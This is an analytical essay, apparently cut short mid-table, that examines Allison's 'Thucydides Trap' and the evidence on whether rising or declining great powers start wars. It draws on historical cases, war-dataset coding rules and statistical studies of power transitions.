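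In the spring of 431 BC, about 300 soldiers from Thebes, an ally of Sparta, entered the Athenian ally Plataea at night and tried to seize it. The Plataeans defeated them and killed the men they captured. About 80 days later, the Spartan king Archidamus led an army into Attica, the territory around Athens.

Although Athens had provoked them, Sparta and its allies voted for war, attacked first and invaded first. Thucydides reports that the Spartans later thought themselves at fault, because their Theban allies had attacked in peacetime and Sparta had refused arbitration.

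It is less certain that Athens was still rising. It had built most of its empire by the 450s and gave up its conquests on the Greek mainland in 446. Kagan argued that Athenian power did not grow in the ten years before the dispute over Corcyra. But Athens's new alliance with Corcyra joined two of the three largest Greek navies, so the Spartans had reason to expect further growth. Lee thinks Sparta acted too late. By 431 Athens had everything it needed to keep an enemy out of the Aegean, which made the Athenians confident enough to refuse Sparta's demand.

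E-International Relations' *Can the United States and China avoid A Thucydides Trap?* claims that Thucydides had no evidence that fear drove the Spartans and admitted that the real cause was "most kept out of sight". Saying he had no evidence goes too far, because Sthenelaidas mentioned Athenian growth just before the vote. However, Thucydides composed the speeches himself. If fear did drive the Spartans, the war that gave the trap its name was a preventive war by a leading land power, and it does not support the popular warning that rising powers attack.

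### Who attacked in Allison's cases?

The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* describes how Allison's team at Harvard chose the cases. The researchers began with broad histories and noted every case in which historians identified competition between a major rising power and a ruling one. They then checked specialist accounts, using *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year.

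The table lists the 12 cases that ended in war, using the labels in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*. If a case includes several wars, the table describes how the first began, except that it covers both of Japan's early wars.

| Date | Ruling power | Rising power | How the fighting began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1521 | France | Hapsburgs | France had its allies invade Hapsburg lands |
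| 1526–29 | Hapsburgs | Ottoman Empire | The Ottomans invaded Hungary, then besieged Vienna |
| 1630 | Hapsburgs | Sweden | Sweden invaded northern Germany |
| 1652 | Dutch Republic | England | England declared war |
| 1688–89 | France | Britain | France crossed the Rhine, and England joined a coalition against it |
| 1792–93 | Britain | France | France invaded the Low Countries and declared war on Britain |
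| 1853–54 | France and Britain | Russia | Russia occupied Ottoman territory, and Britain and France declared war on Russia |
| 1870 | France | Prussia | France declared war after Prussia provoked it |
| 1894, 1904 | China and Russia | Japan | Japan went to war with each in turn |
| 1914 | Britain | Germany | Germany invaded Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany |
| 1939 | Britain, France and the Soviet Union | Germany | Germany invaded Poland, and Britain and France declared war on Germany |
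| 1941 | United States | Japan | Japan attacked Pearl Harbor |

The rising power was the first to attack any country in nine cases, and the ruling power was first in three. The rising power was the first to go to war with the other in seven cases, and the ruling power in five. The counts differ because some wars began when one power attacked a third country.

### Are the powers correctly identified?

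The totals also depend on whether states are correctly labeled as rising or ruling powers. Levy says in DiCicco and colleagues that Allison wrongly presents the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany and adds only a few pages on Russia at the end of his chapter. The Belfer Center does describe a second trap, between Germany and a rising Russia, in which Germany was the fearful leading power.

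Japan also attacked in 1941 because its position was weakening. If we move both cases from the rising powers to the states that feared decline, the number of first attacks by rising powers falls from nine to seven, and the number by states that feared decline rises from three to five.

Fear can also drive a clearly rising state to war. In the 1620s the Hapsburg general Wallenstein planned a Baltic fleet that he considered defensive. King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden told his nobles that the Hapsburgs would press into Sweden unless someone resisted them, and argued for moving the war onto enemy soil. He was also joining a religious war that had begun 12 years earlier, and France promised him a million livres a year to fight it.

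Russia looked stronger before the Crimean War than it was. Its army had grown larger than those of Britain and France combined, but the war showed how backward its equipment and organization were. Britain and France correctly saw that Russia was expanding but overestimated how dangerous it had become.

Two of the peaceful cases are also doubtful. The Soviet Union overtook the United States in steel production and military spending in the early 1970s but never came close in total output. In the post-1990 case, Germany has been an ally of Britain and France, the two powers it supposedly threatened to displace.

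Chan uses two attacks from 1941 to question whether the balance of power between two states explains much. Germany invaded a weaker Soviet Union in June, and Japan attacked a stronger United States in December. Rising and ruling powers can have many other reasons to fight or to hold back, and Allison's list does not separate these reasons from the effect of the power shift.

### Does 12 out of 16 mean anything?

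In *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, Hanania (2021) argues that Allison's count cannot support a forecast about the United States and China. He finds the definitions too vague, since a "rapid shift" in power could take two years or several decades. He also lists changes that Allison leaves out of the count, including nuclear weapons, faster communication between leaders, and satellites that make it easier to judge a rival's strength.

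Allison's project was considering 14 more cases, of which 7 ended in war. Removing doubtful cases changes the share that ended in war less than adding these 14 or counting only recent cases does.

| Cases included | Wars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allison's original list | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Without Sweden in 1630, Russia in 1853 and Japan in 1941 | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| Also without the Cold War and Germany since 1990 | 9 of 11 | 82% |
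| Original list plus the 14 candidates | 19 of 30 | 63% |
| Only cases since 1950, from all 30 | 1 of 7 | 14% |

The First World War stays in every total that covers 1914, because correcting the pairing changes which side attacked but not whether there was a war. The original list also leaves out some wars that would strengthen Allison's case. Levy considers France's replacement of Spain as Europe's leading power a clear power transition, and the two countries fought from 1635 to 1659.

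If war and peace were equally likely, chance would produce 12 or more wars in 16 cases about 4 percent of the time, and 19 or more in 30 cases about 10 percent of the time. The longer list is therefore weaker evidence that such contests usually end in war. The recent cases are too few to show how much the risk has fallen, but they make the 75 percent figure a poor estimate of the risk today.

Hanania's most serious objection is that Allison chose rivals and then counted how often they fought. He compares this to using the most aggressive men in a bar to predict whether any two strong men will fight. Suppose 40 states rise quickly, 16 of them become rivals of the ruling power, and 12 of those rivalries end in war. The chance of war is 75 percent once a rivalry exists but only 30 percent when a state starts to rise. Hanania points out that the United States replaced France as the leading outside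 power in Southeast Asia without a contest, so the case is not on Allison's list.

The Belfer Center replies that it tried to include every case since 1500, and that selection bias does not arise when researchers study all the cases. But even a complete list would include only states that had become rivals. Governments can learn something from it about the danger once they are rivals, but little about whether growth alone will make them rivals. To measure the effect of a power shift, researchers would also need to compare these cases with rivalries in which power was stable.

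Allison also replies that critics misunderstand his purpose. In an appendix to his book, "Seven Straw Men", he agrees that the list is too small to support laws and says he wanted to explore a phenomenon. Yet he wrote in *The Atlantic* in 2015 that, "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not" between the United States and China. Hanania objects that this is a forecast and needs the kind of evidence that Allison says the list cannot provide.

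### Is the trap just power transition theory?

In his introduction to the roundtable on Chan's book, the political scientist Jonathan DiCicco says Allison owes a lot to Organski, perhaps more than he acknowledges. Tadeusz Kugler complains that Allison used almost the same national examples as *The War Ledger* without the same care over definitions and measurement.

Allison's list, however, does not record whether the rising power was dissatisfied, which was Organski's condition for war. Leaving this out avoids having to measure dissatisfaction, but makes it harder to tell a dangerous rise from a harmless one.

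David Kang and Xinru Ma object that power transition theories draw mostly on European history. In a 2018 article in *The Washington Quarterly*, they argue that China dominated East Asia for long periods without a rival of similar size, and that its dynasties usually fell because of problems at home. The end of the Ming dynasty only partly fits this account. Chinese rebels took Beijing in 1644 and the emperor killed himself, but the dynasty had also been fighting the rising Manchus for decades, and the Manchus soon captured the city. Ja Ian Chong adds that Chinese dynasties were very good at conquest. East Asia's past is a reason to doubt that Europe's pattern is universal, but it is not a reason to assume that China will rise peacefully.

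### Xi Jinping's use of the phrase

The phrase "Thucydides Trap" spread quickly in discussions of China. Hanania found that no more than 7 works a year on Google Scholar mentioned both the phrase and China before 2013, but more than 500 did in 2019. Allison briefed staff of the US National Security Council in 2017, and officials who favoured a tougher policy towards China took up the idea.

According to Financial Express' *What is the ‘Thucydides Trap’?*, Xi Jinping has used the phrase since at least 2014, including with President Joe Biden in November 2024. On 14 May 2026, he asked Donald Trump in Beijing whether their countries could overcome the trap and create a new kind of relationship between great powers, and warned him about Taiwan. In CNA's *Xi’s ‘Thucydides’ Trap’ warning during summit with Trump revives debate over US-China*, Allison said both leaders were determined to avoid the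 trap. He called their agreement to seek "constructive strategic stability" a step in the right direction, though hard to carry out.

Xi was more definite at the White House in September, when he said, "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome." *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (Wang, 2026) quotes his claim that China's "great rejuvenation" and making America great again can "go hand in hand". Wang thinks Xi wants each country to stop treating the other's success as a threat to its existence. *Xi recupera la 'trampa de Tucídides' ante Trump* (Barragán, 2026) also says Beijing rejects the idea that its rise must lead to confrontation.

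Other commentators think the phrase also puts pressure on Washington. The Greek site Gazzetta reports *The Wall Street Journal*'s view that Xi is asking the United States to accept China's rise without trying to block it. On that reading, the danger comes from American fear rather than Chinese ambition. Financial Express notes that the phrase makes disputes over trade, technology and Taiwan look like part of a larger test of coexistence. That framing may help China by drawing attention away from what each side has done in a particular dispute.

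Miles Yu of the Hudson Institute dismissed the trap after the May summit as an overhyped cliché that makes war seem inevitable. Lawrence Freedman (2017), a historian of strategy, argued that the risk lies in specific disputes, such as those over Taiwan and the South China Sea, where much depends on how far China pushes its claims and on what third parties do.

In November 2026, after a Communist Party meeting that purged many senior officers, Lee drew a different lesson from Thucydides than Xi does. According to IGCC, the University of California institute that published his article, he advises the United States to keep investing in forces and alliances to deter China, because Sparta waited too long to answer Athens. Stronger American forces may prevent a war if China is more likely to attack, but if the greater danger is that either government will attack because it fears decline, an arms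 build-up may increase that fear.

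## Who counts as having started a war?

The number of wars on Allison's list that rising powers started depends on whether an attack on any country counts or only an attack on the main rival. Other definitions would change the total again. Researchers can define the state that started a war as the one that made the first large-scale attack, declared war, made the first threat or military move, issued the demand that made war likely, or decided to accept war.

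The state that decides on or declares war can easily be different from the state that attacks first. Suppose that in January the government of state A secretly decides to fight for a province that belongs to state B. It demands the province in March, and in April B sends warships to A's coast as a warning. A declares war in May, but its army is not ready, and B invades first in June. A started the war if the criterion is the decision to fight, the demand or the declaration of war, but B started it if the criterion is the first military move or the first large-scale attack. If A is the rising state, researchers can therefore count this war as evidence for or against power transition theory, depending on the criterion they use.

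### The first attack in strength

Many statistical studies take their list of wars from the Correlates of War project. Its codebook, Sarkees's *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)* (2023), defines an interstate war as sustained combat between the armed forces of two or more states that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. A state counts as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops or suffers 100 battle deaths. Each participant's entry records whether it was an initiator.

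The project's founders, David Singer and Melvin Small, relied on the consensus of historians to decide which side "made the first attack in strength" on the other's armies or territory. Sarkees, in *The COW Typology of War*, stresses that they were not trying to identify the aggressor or the state that caused the war. An initiator may have been responding to a provocation. Several states can also be initiators of the same war, as Japan, Britain, Russia, France and the United States are for the Boxer Rebellion in China in 1900.

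The rule is hard to apply when an army occupies undefended land and the other side fires first. Sarkees writes that Small and Singer seem to have treated the Mexican-American War and the Sino-Indian War differently in this respect. She suggests looking at how far the occupier has gone. A state that launches a massive attack on troops holding a little disputed land is probably the initiator, but a state that attacks an army marching on its capital is not. The Crimean War falls between these cases. Russia occupied Moldavia and Wallachia without a fight in July 1853, and the Ottoman Empire declared war and attacked Russian forces that autumn.

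Declaring war does not make a state the initiator under this rule. The project uses the date of a declaration only to mark the beginning of a war, and only if sustained combat follows immediately.

### Threats and shows of force

The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* lists cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. A dispute can begin with a threat or a show of force, so the state that starts it may not be the one that starts any war that follows.

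This data set counts a declaration of war as a use of force, even if no fighting follows. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *Codebook for War Declaration Militarized Interstate Incidents (MIIs)*, object that most declarations are political statements. The most common kind came from states that declared war on an Axis power to take part in the conference that founded the United Nations. Iran's declaration against Japan in March 1945 has the same hostility level as active combat, though the two countries never fought.

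The data divide the states in each dispute into two sides, and Side A is the side that acted first. This can be misleading in a dispute with many participants, as *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0* (Maoz, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) shows. Jordan is on Side A with Iraq in the Gulf War of 1990–91, although it took no military action. A program that splits the dispute into pairs of states would therefore make Jordan the initiator against every member of the coalition.

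Maoz and colleagues look at each pair of states separately and identify which one first threatened or used force against the other. In the Gulf War, they count Iraq as the initiator against Kuwait, but the United States as the initiator against Iraq, because the United States sent forces to the Saudi border before Iraq had taken any action against it.

### Acting first and seeking change

The dispute data have separate entries for whether a state acted first and whether it was revisionist, meaning that it wanted to change the status quo. The two entries need not match. In 1990 Iraq acted first against Kuwait and was revisionist, since it wanted to take over the country. In the pair-by-pair coding, the United States acted first against Iraq, but it wanted to protect Saudi Arabia and restore Kuwait's independence.

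A researcher who tests power transition theory by looking only at who acted first could therefore mistake a defender of the status quo for a challenger. Some researchers avoid this by requiring Side A to be the revisionist side, but they can't use the same data to test whether revisionist states usually act first, because they have assumed the answer.

### Errors and arbitrary choices

Coders often cannot tell which state fired first in a clash. When a confrontation begins with such a clash, Side A is the state with the lower country number, according to a University of Alabama codebook (2023) for Gibler and Miller's data on confrontations. The United States is number 2 and China is number 710, so the United States would be Side A in any confrontation with China that began this way. Clashes have no direction, according to a related University of Alabama codebook, so anyone who treats Side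 A as the attacker in these cases will blame one state because of its number.

Researchers who apply the same rules also reach different results. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* (Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, 2014) used the Correlates of War criteria to recheck that project's 95 interstate wars. More than 30 percent needed a correction to the initiator, the outcome, the list of participants or the war's inclusion in the data. *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* (Gibler, Miller and Little) changed more than 72 percent of the dispute data and recommended removing 373 disputes. Many of these corrections may not affect who acted first, but the conclusion of a small study of power transitions could change if even two or three initiators were wrong.

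### France and Prussia in 1870

In 1870 Leopold of Hohenzollern, a relative of the Prussian king, became a candidate for the vacant Spanish throne. Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, had secretly encouraged the plan, which the French saw as a threat of encirclement. On 6 July the French foreign minister, the Duke of Gramont, warned in parliament that France would not allow it. In the data in *Steps to War Assignment and Instructions*, a university teaching page, the dispute begins on that day, with France alone on Side A.

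Leopold's candidacy ended on 12 July, but France then demanded that King Wilhelm promise never to support it again. The king refused politely at the spa town of Ems. Bismarck shortened the telegram reporting the conversation so that the refusal sounded like an insult, and gave it to the press. France declared war on 19 July.

France therefore made the first threat, issued the final demand and declared war. It also attacked first, at Saarbrücken on 2 August, but only a small garrison held the town, and German armies began the first major offensive two days later. Sarkees gives 19 July as the first day of the war, so the project seems to have used the date of the declaration here, even though no large attack came for two weeks.

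Prussia started the Franco-Prussian War only if provoking a war, or deciding on one beforehand, counts as starting it. Historians disagree about whether Bismarck wanted war from the start or took advantage of French mistakes. Even if he did want it, his provocation depended on French ministers being willing to fight over an insult. Power transition theorists who call this an attack by a rising Prussia need a broader definition of starting a war than the Correlates of War rule. Under that definition, they must also count a declining state as the initiator if it provoked a rising one into attacking.

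### Japan and Russia in 1904

It is clearer who struck first in 1904 than who began the dispute. Japanese ships attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, in Manchuria, on the night of 8 February. But Russia had sent troops into Manchuria during the Boxer Rebellion, and in 1903 it halted the withdrawal it had promised China. A researcher could count those troops as a threat to Japan, or disregard them because Manchuria was Chinese territory.

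Russia and Japan each feared what the other could do from Korea. Gill-Tiney reports that the Russian foreign minister, Count Lamsdorf, told Itō in 1901 that Japanese bases on the Korean coast would threaten communications between Port Arthur and Vladivostok. A German adviser to the Japanese army had compared Korea to a dagger pointed at Japan.

Japan had been rising for decades, but its military advantage in the region would not last. Most of Russia's navy was in Europe, and its railway across Siberia still had a gap at Lake Baikal. Gill-Tiney thinks Japan would have found it much harder, perhaps impossible, to land troops in Korea or Manchuria if Russia had moved its European fleet to the Pacific before the war. Russia did not send that fleet until October 1904. The heavier ships took seven months to travel 30,000 kilometres, and the Japanese sank nearly the entire fleet at Tsushima in May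 1905.

Power transition theorists can point to Japan's long rise and its dissatisfaction with Russia's position in East Asia, and preventive war theorists to the Russian reinforcements. A preventive motive required Japan's leaders to believe only that Russia's forces in the region would grow faster than their own over the next few years, even if they did not think their country had peaked. Copeland's version of preventive war theory fits less well, because Japan was not the leading military power.

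### Germany in 1939

Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, and Britain and France declared war on Germany two days later. A researcher who counted only declarations of war between great powers would conclude that two declining states had attacked a rising one.

Maoz and colleagues ignore declarations of war that aren't followed by sustained combat. They date Britain and France's war with Germany from 9 April 1940, when the three countries' troops fought in Norway. But French troops had already advanced a few miles into Germany in September 1939. Maoz and colleagues define a battle as a confrontation in which at least one side deploys 1,000 troops or suffers 100 deaths, and the French advance seems to qualify. Counting it would make France the first to attack in its war with Germany, which would be a poor account of how the war began.

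Copeland argues that Germany's main rival was the Soviet Union. Germany had gained on Britain and France during the 1930s, but the Soviet Union had far more people and land and was industrializing quickly, so German leaders expected to fall behind it. Fogg likewise suggests that Germany may have fought a rising Russia preventively in both world wars. In this interpretation, Germany fought in the west first so that it could later turn east.

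Hitler's own statements partly support Copeland. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany must act by 1943–45 at the latest, because by then other countries' rearmament would be eroding its lead. But he had already called in the 1920s for conquest in the east, when the Soviet Union was weak. Fear of Soviet growth may therefore explain the timing of Hitler's war better than his reasons for it. He also signed a pact with Stalin about a week before invading Poland, and Soviet supplies helped Germany fight in the west.

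| | 1870 | 1904 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First large-scale attack** | France, or Prussia if Saarbrücken was too small to count | Japan | Germany, against Poland |
| **Declaration of war** | France | Neither before the attack | Britain and France, against Germany |
| **First threat or military move** | France | Japan, or Russia if its troops in Manchuria count | Germany, if the crisis began when it occupied Prague in March |
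| **Demand that made war likely** | France, or Prussia if the Spanish candidacy counts | Japan over Korea, or Russia over Manchuria | Germany, over Danzig |
| **Decision to accept war** | France, and perhaps Prussia earlier | Japan | Germany, then Britain and France |
| **Trend against each rival** | Prussia was rising against France | Japan had risen against Russia but expected to lose its local advantage | Germany had risen against Britain and France but, for Copeland, expected to decline against the Soviet Union |
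| **Theory that could claim the case** | Power transition if Prussia started it; preventive war if France did | Power transition over decades; preventive war over the next few years | Power transition if Britain and France were the main rivals; Copeland's theory if the Soviet Union was |

### How the same attacker can be rising and declining

Whether a state is rising or declining depends on the period as well as on the rival. Suppose an attacker has two rivals, W to the west and E to the east. The table gives the attacker's military power divided by each rival's.

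| | Ten years ago | Now | In 3 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with W** | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| **Compared with E** | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Suppose an attacker has two rivals, W and E. It has risen relative to both over the past ten years. Over the next three years it will decline relative to both, perhaps because it rearmed early and they are catching up. Over the next ten years it will rise relative to W and decline relative to E. All these descriptions are accurate, so a researcher who wants to call the attacker either rising or declining can find one that fits.

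The choice of rival matters most for Germany in 1914 and 1939, and the choice of period matters most for Japan in 1904 and 1941. Most data sets measure past changes in power, so they are more useful for testing whether a state has caught up than for testing preventive war theory, which depends on what leaders expect to happen next.

### Provocation, allies and joint responsibility

Governments have good reason to hide a provocation. Maoz and colleagues describe how allies that want to attack a common enemy may arrange for one of them to provoke it, so that the others can join in when it responds. They cite the First Balkan War of 1912 and the Sinai War of 1956. In 1956 Israel attacked Egypt under a secret agreement with Britain and France, which then intervened while claiming to separate the two armies. On the day of the attack, an outside observer would have seen only Israel as the initiator.

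Counting only the first attack avoids arguments about secret motives, but it misses plans to provoke the other side into attacking first. Counting provocation as well can capture such plans, but the documents needed to prove them may stay secret for decades, and some governments destroy them. It also lets critics trace the cause further and further back. For example, Bismarck's telegram followed a French demand, which followed a candidacy for the Spanish throne that Bismarck had encouraged.

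Allies also complicate the question of who attacked whom. The first fighting may involve a smaller country, as when Thebes attacked Plataea in 431 BC, and the main rivals may join later. A researcher can treat the whole conflict as one war with one initiating side, or as several wars between pairs of states. The first method makes Germany the initiator against Britain in 1939 because Germany attacked Poland, while the second depends on what Britain and Germany did to each other. Neither method shows whether Germany wanted to fight Britain or only accepted the risk.

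### War guilt and the historical record

Victors often write the first official account of who started a war. In the Treaty of Versailles, the Allies made Germany accept responsibility for the losses caused by the aggression of Germany and its allies. The German government published documents and supported research to dispute this throughout the 1920s. After the Second World War, an international tribunal at Nuremberg convicted German leaders of planning aggressive war. One of the judges came from the Soviet Union, which had invaded Poland and Finland in 1939.

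The evidence that Germany was responsible for the war in 1939 is overwhelming, even without that tribunal's verdict. But in less clear cases, Correlates of War coders can inherit older biases when they rely on the consensus of historians. If victors blame the losers and challengers usually lose, the record will exaggerate how often challengers start wars.

The surviving evidence may also favour the view that declining powers start wars. The Allies captured large German archives in 1945, so historians know a great deal about German leaders' fears of decline. They have had much less access to Soviet records, so a lack of documents showing similar fears among Soviet leaders is weak evidence that they had none.

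### What a fair test must fix in advance

A researcher choosing among five possible starting acts, two rivals and three time periods could classify the same war in 30 ways. Anyone who made these choices after learning how the war began could make most wars fit either theory. For a fair test, researchers have to settle on one set of choices for every war before looking at how each began.

The first large-scale attack is the easiest act to verify, but researchers should also record who made the first threat and who wanted change. They can then show whether their conclusion depends on the rule they use to decide who started a war. If they include provocation, they need a definition that applies equally to rising and declining states. They might count an act as a provocation only if records from the time show that the government expected its rival to respond with force.

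Researchers should choose a state's rivals by a general rule, such as including every great power whose army could reach it, and not just the ones it ended up fighting. They should also decide how many years ahead to look and estimate leaders' expectations from forecasts, budgets and intelligence reports written before the war. Later events are a poor guide to those expectations because war changes the balance of power. For example, Russia's collapse in 1917 does not show that German leaders were wrong in 1914 to expect Russia to grow stronger.

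Researchers must also decide how many times to count the same decision. Germany's invasion of Poland eventually led to fighting between many pairs of states, and counting each pair separately would make one government's choice look like dozens. To limit bias, the people who identify the initiator should not know which state their colleagues have classified as declining.

Supporters of each theory should say what would count against it. The clearest evidence against preventive war theory would be an unprovoked attack by a state whose prospects were improving against all its main rivals, in both the short and the long run. The clearest evidence against power transition theory would be an unprovoked attack by a dominant state on a satisfied rising one. None of the wars of 1870, 1904 and 1939 clearly fits either description.

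## What do the statistical tests show?

Most statistical studies of power transitions cannot show whether rising or declining states start wars, because they record only whether two states fought. They can show whether war is more likely when two states are nearly equal in power, or while one is overtaking the other. To tell which side started a war, researchers must also record which state was rising and which acted first, but few have done so.

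Suppose that 20 of 100 pairs of states near parity go to war, compared with 5 of 100 other pairs. War is then four times as common near parity, whether rising states started all 20 of those wars or none of them. Researchers who make this comparison are not testing which side starts wars, so their results are not evidence that rising powers attack, although some writers cite them as such.

### Organski and Kugler's small table

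The best-known result comes from Organski and Kugler's *The War Ledger*. They divided the years from roughly 1860 to 1975 into periods of about 20 years and compared pairs of the strongest states in each period. They measured power by gross national product.

| Relative power of the pair | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, with no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, with one state overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

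Half of the pairs in which one power overtook the other went to war, and no other pair did. The table therefore supports the claim that overtaking is dangerous, but not that parity is dangerous by itself, since the six equal pairs in which neither power overtook the other all stayed at peace.

If the five pairs that went to war had been drawn at random from the 20, the chance that all five involved an overtaking would have been less than 2 percent. But this calculation treats the five as separate events. Organski and Kugler studied only four major wars (the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars), and one war can add several pairs to the table. If the five pairs came from just two wars, the chance that both wars would coincide with an overtaking rises to about 24 percent. The table also does not show who attacked. Organski and Kugler's view that the challenger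 attacks after overtaking the dominant state depends on how they interpreted the same few wars.

Houweling and Siccama raised serious objections to this procedure in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (1988). They repeated the test with all the great powers instead of only the leading contenders, and still found an association between transitions and war. Their *Escalation to world war* (1992) then examined how transitions between pairs of states affect the whole system and contribute to world wars. This work strengthens the case that overtaking is dangerous, but it studies the outbreak of war, not which side attacks.

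Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They find that power transitions are remarkably rare and usually peaceful, and that they result from wars more often than they cause them. They also find that differences in economic growth seldom produce transitions. They reject the theory's starting point too, denying that any state has dominated the European or international system long enough to order it at the other great powers' expense.

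If wars cause transitions, a test that uses long periods can easily get the order of events wrong. Suppose two states fight in year 5 of a 20-year period, and the war ruins one of them, so the other overtakes it in year 15. A researcher who records only that the period contained both a war and an overtaking will count the case as support for power transition theory, even though the war came first.

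### When would a rising state fight?

Kim and Morrow wanted to know why some power shifts lead to war and others do not, so they modelled the decisions of a rising state and a declining one and tested the model on pairs of great powers. In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight if war would do it less harm, if it benefits less from the status quo, and if it is more inclined to take risks.

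A simplified example shows how the last two conditions work together. Suppose the rising state would have a 40 percent chance of winning everything in a war, which is worth 1, and would lose 0.05 by fighting. War is then worth 0.40 minus 0.05, or 0.35. In the model, the state's present share, s, is worth s to the power r, where r is below 1 for a cautious government and above 1 for one that likes to gamble. The state fights if its present share is worth less than 0.35.

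| Attitude to risk | Value of a 30% share | Value of a 45% share |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious (r = 0.5) | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Neutral (r = 1) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Risk-seeking (r = 1.5) | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The cautious government keeps the peace whether it has 30 or 45 percent, and the risk-seeking one fights in both cases. Dissatisfaction changes only the decision of the neutral government, which would fight if it had 30 percent but not if it had 45. A researcher who measured dissatisfaction without considering attitudes to risk would therefore find that dissatisfaction predicts war only some of the time.

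In the full model, a rising state is more willing to fight when it is growing more slowly, presumably because it has less to gain by waiting. This agrees with the bargaining argument that a fast-growing state should be patient. These results hold for typical values, but they can fail when the rising state has less than about a fifth of what is at stake, which is when we would expect it to be most dissatisfied.

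Kim and Morrow argue that parity has no special importance, since a predictable shift should affect a rising state's demands the same way whether it takes that state to 70, 100 or 130 percent of its rival's power. They also doubt that grievances can build up until they cause a great war, because a declining state that sees the shift coming will grant concessions along the way.

They still have to explain why great wars have followed transitions. They argue that no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, but that transitions set off small wars, which grow when other powers join in. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, and the First World War with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia. If this argument is right, a researcher who looks only at pairs of great powers will often miss the decision that started the fighting.

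The younger Moltke is a problem for this argument because he pressed for war in 1914 while expecting it to be ruinous. Leaders may accept a war they expect to be terrible if they believe a later one would be worse. But the point about other powers joining in does not depend on this assumption, and it fits both world wars.

Kim and Morrow's results also indicate that measures of a state's power must include the support it can expect from its allies. Declining states tend to look for allies, so the real overtaking may come well after the rising state has passed its rival in domestic resources. Researchers who ignore allies would then date the transition too early and might conclude that the challenger waited to attack until it was safely ahead, even though the two sides were still about equal.

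Lemke and Werner's *Power Parity, Commitment to Change, and War* (1996) provides better evidence about parity. They found that, both among the great powers and in South America, war was more likely between states at parity, and especially likely if there was also an extraordinary military build-up. But they treated a build-up by the weaker state as a commitment to changing the status quo and a build-up by the stronger state as a commitment to keeping it. This assumes that the dominant state defends the status quo, which is one of the points in dispute.

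### Who began the wars?

Fogg's thesis comes closer than the other studies that compare pairs of states to directly testing which side starts transition wars. He collected data on nearly every pair of states for each year from 1821 to 2001 and measured their power with CINC. He also gave each pair a relevance score, which is higher when the two states are close together and when the stronger one is very powerful.

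Fogg then used two definitions of a transition. The broad one covers pairs that are both in the top 10 percent for relevance and among the 10 percent closest to parity. The narrow one uses 5 percent for each.

| Pairs of states | Yearly observations | Wars | Share of observations with a new war | Wars begun by the revisionist state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 572,424 | 616 | 0.11% | – |
| Broad definition of a transition | 4,564 | 146 | 3.2% | 49% |
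| Narrow definition of a transition | 1,152 | 51 | 4.4% | 53% |

War was about 29 times as common in the broad group as among all pairs, and about 40 times as common in the narrow group. Much of this difference comes from relevance rather than parity, since powerful neighbours fight more often than small, distant states do. In the 1 percent of observations with the highest relevance, war broke out about 5 percent of the time, whatever the balance of power. The fair comparison is therefore between relevant pairs that are near parity and relevant pairs that are not.

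Revisionist states began about half of the wars in each group, close to what we would expect by chance. If we treat the wars as random samples, the true share plausibly lies between 41 and 57 percent in the broad group and between 39 and 67 percent in the narrow one. Fogg concludes that revisionism has little or no effect on which state begins a transition war.

That result is useful evidence against the claim that the dissatisfied state nearly always attacks. It does not show how often the rising state attacks, because the data record which state wanted change, not which was gaining power. Suppose each of the 146 wars had one revisionist, which was the rising state in 100 wars and the declining state in 46. Rising states could then have begun anywhere from 26 to 118 of the wars, or 18 to 81 percent. Fogg treats "rising" and "revisionist" as nearly the same thing, so his percentages seem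 to bear on the question more directly than they do.

He also counts every use of force as a war, so many of his transition wars, such as Britain and Germany in 1899 and the United States and the Soviet Union in 1958, were not wars in the ordinary sense. A state that fires on a patrol boat may have very different motives from one that invades its neighbour. In some cases, both sides appear in the data as defenders of the status quo, so no revisionist could have begun the fighting.

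His method also leaves out several of the wars that theorists argue about most. The Russo-Japanese War is missing because most Russians lived in Europe, so the relevance score places Japan far from Russia. The 1962 war between China and India is missing because the two countries never reach parity on CINC. He had to exclude states less than five years old, which removes the 1948 Arab-Israeli war, yet he later uses that war as his first example of an attack by status quo states. In another of his examples, Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, a great power fought a much weaker country, so the case provides little evidence about war at parity.

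### Fast and slow transitions

Fogg also found that war was more likely when the power gap between two states was changing quickly, even after he accounted for the size of the gap. In one of his models, a pair whose gap was changing one standard deviation faster than average had roughly a 0.3 percent chance of war in a year, compared with 0.1 percent for the average pair.

Preventive war theorists would expect this result, but it applies to widening gaps as well as closing ones because Fogg measured only the size of the change, not its direction. He also acknowledges that the expectation of war may cause the change in power. A government that expects an attack will rearm, which raises its CINC score, so its preparations will look like a power shift that came before the war.

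A 1997 study by Alsharabati, which Fogg cites, found that slow transitions were more dangerous because the two states spend longer near parity. Both findings can be right. For example, a 4 percent yearly risk of war over a fast, 10-year transition gives a total risk of about 34 percent, while a 2 percent yearly risk over a slow, 30-year transition gives about 45 percent. The fast transition would therefore look more dangerous in a study that counts each year separately, but less dangerous in one that counts whole transitions.

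### The disputes of rising powers

Gill-Tiney's data cover 368 disputes involving 13 rising powers, which spent a total of 420 years rising between 1816 and 2010. He included only disputes that also involved a weaker state or colony, because his theory is about competition over such places.

| Type of dispute | Number | Share of all 368 |
|---|---|---|
| Force used by at least one side | 254 | 69% |
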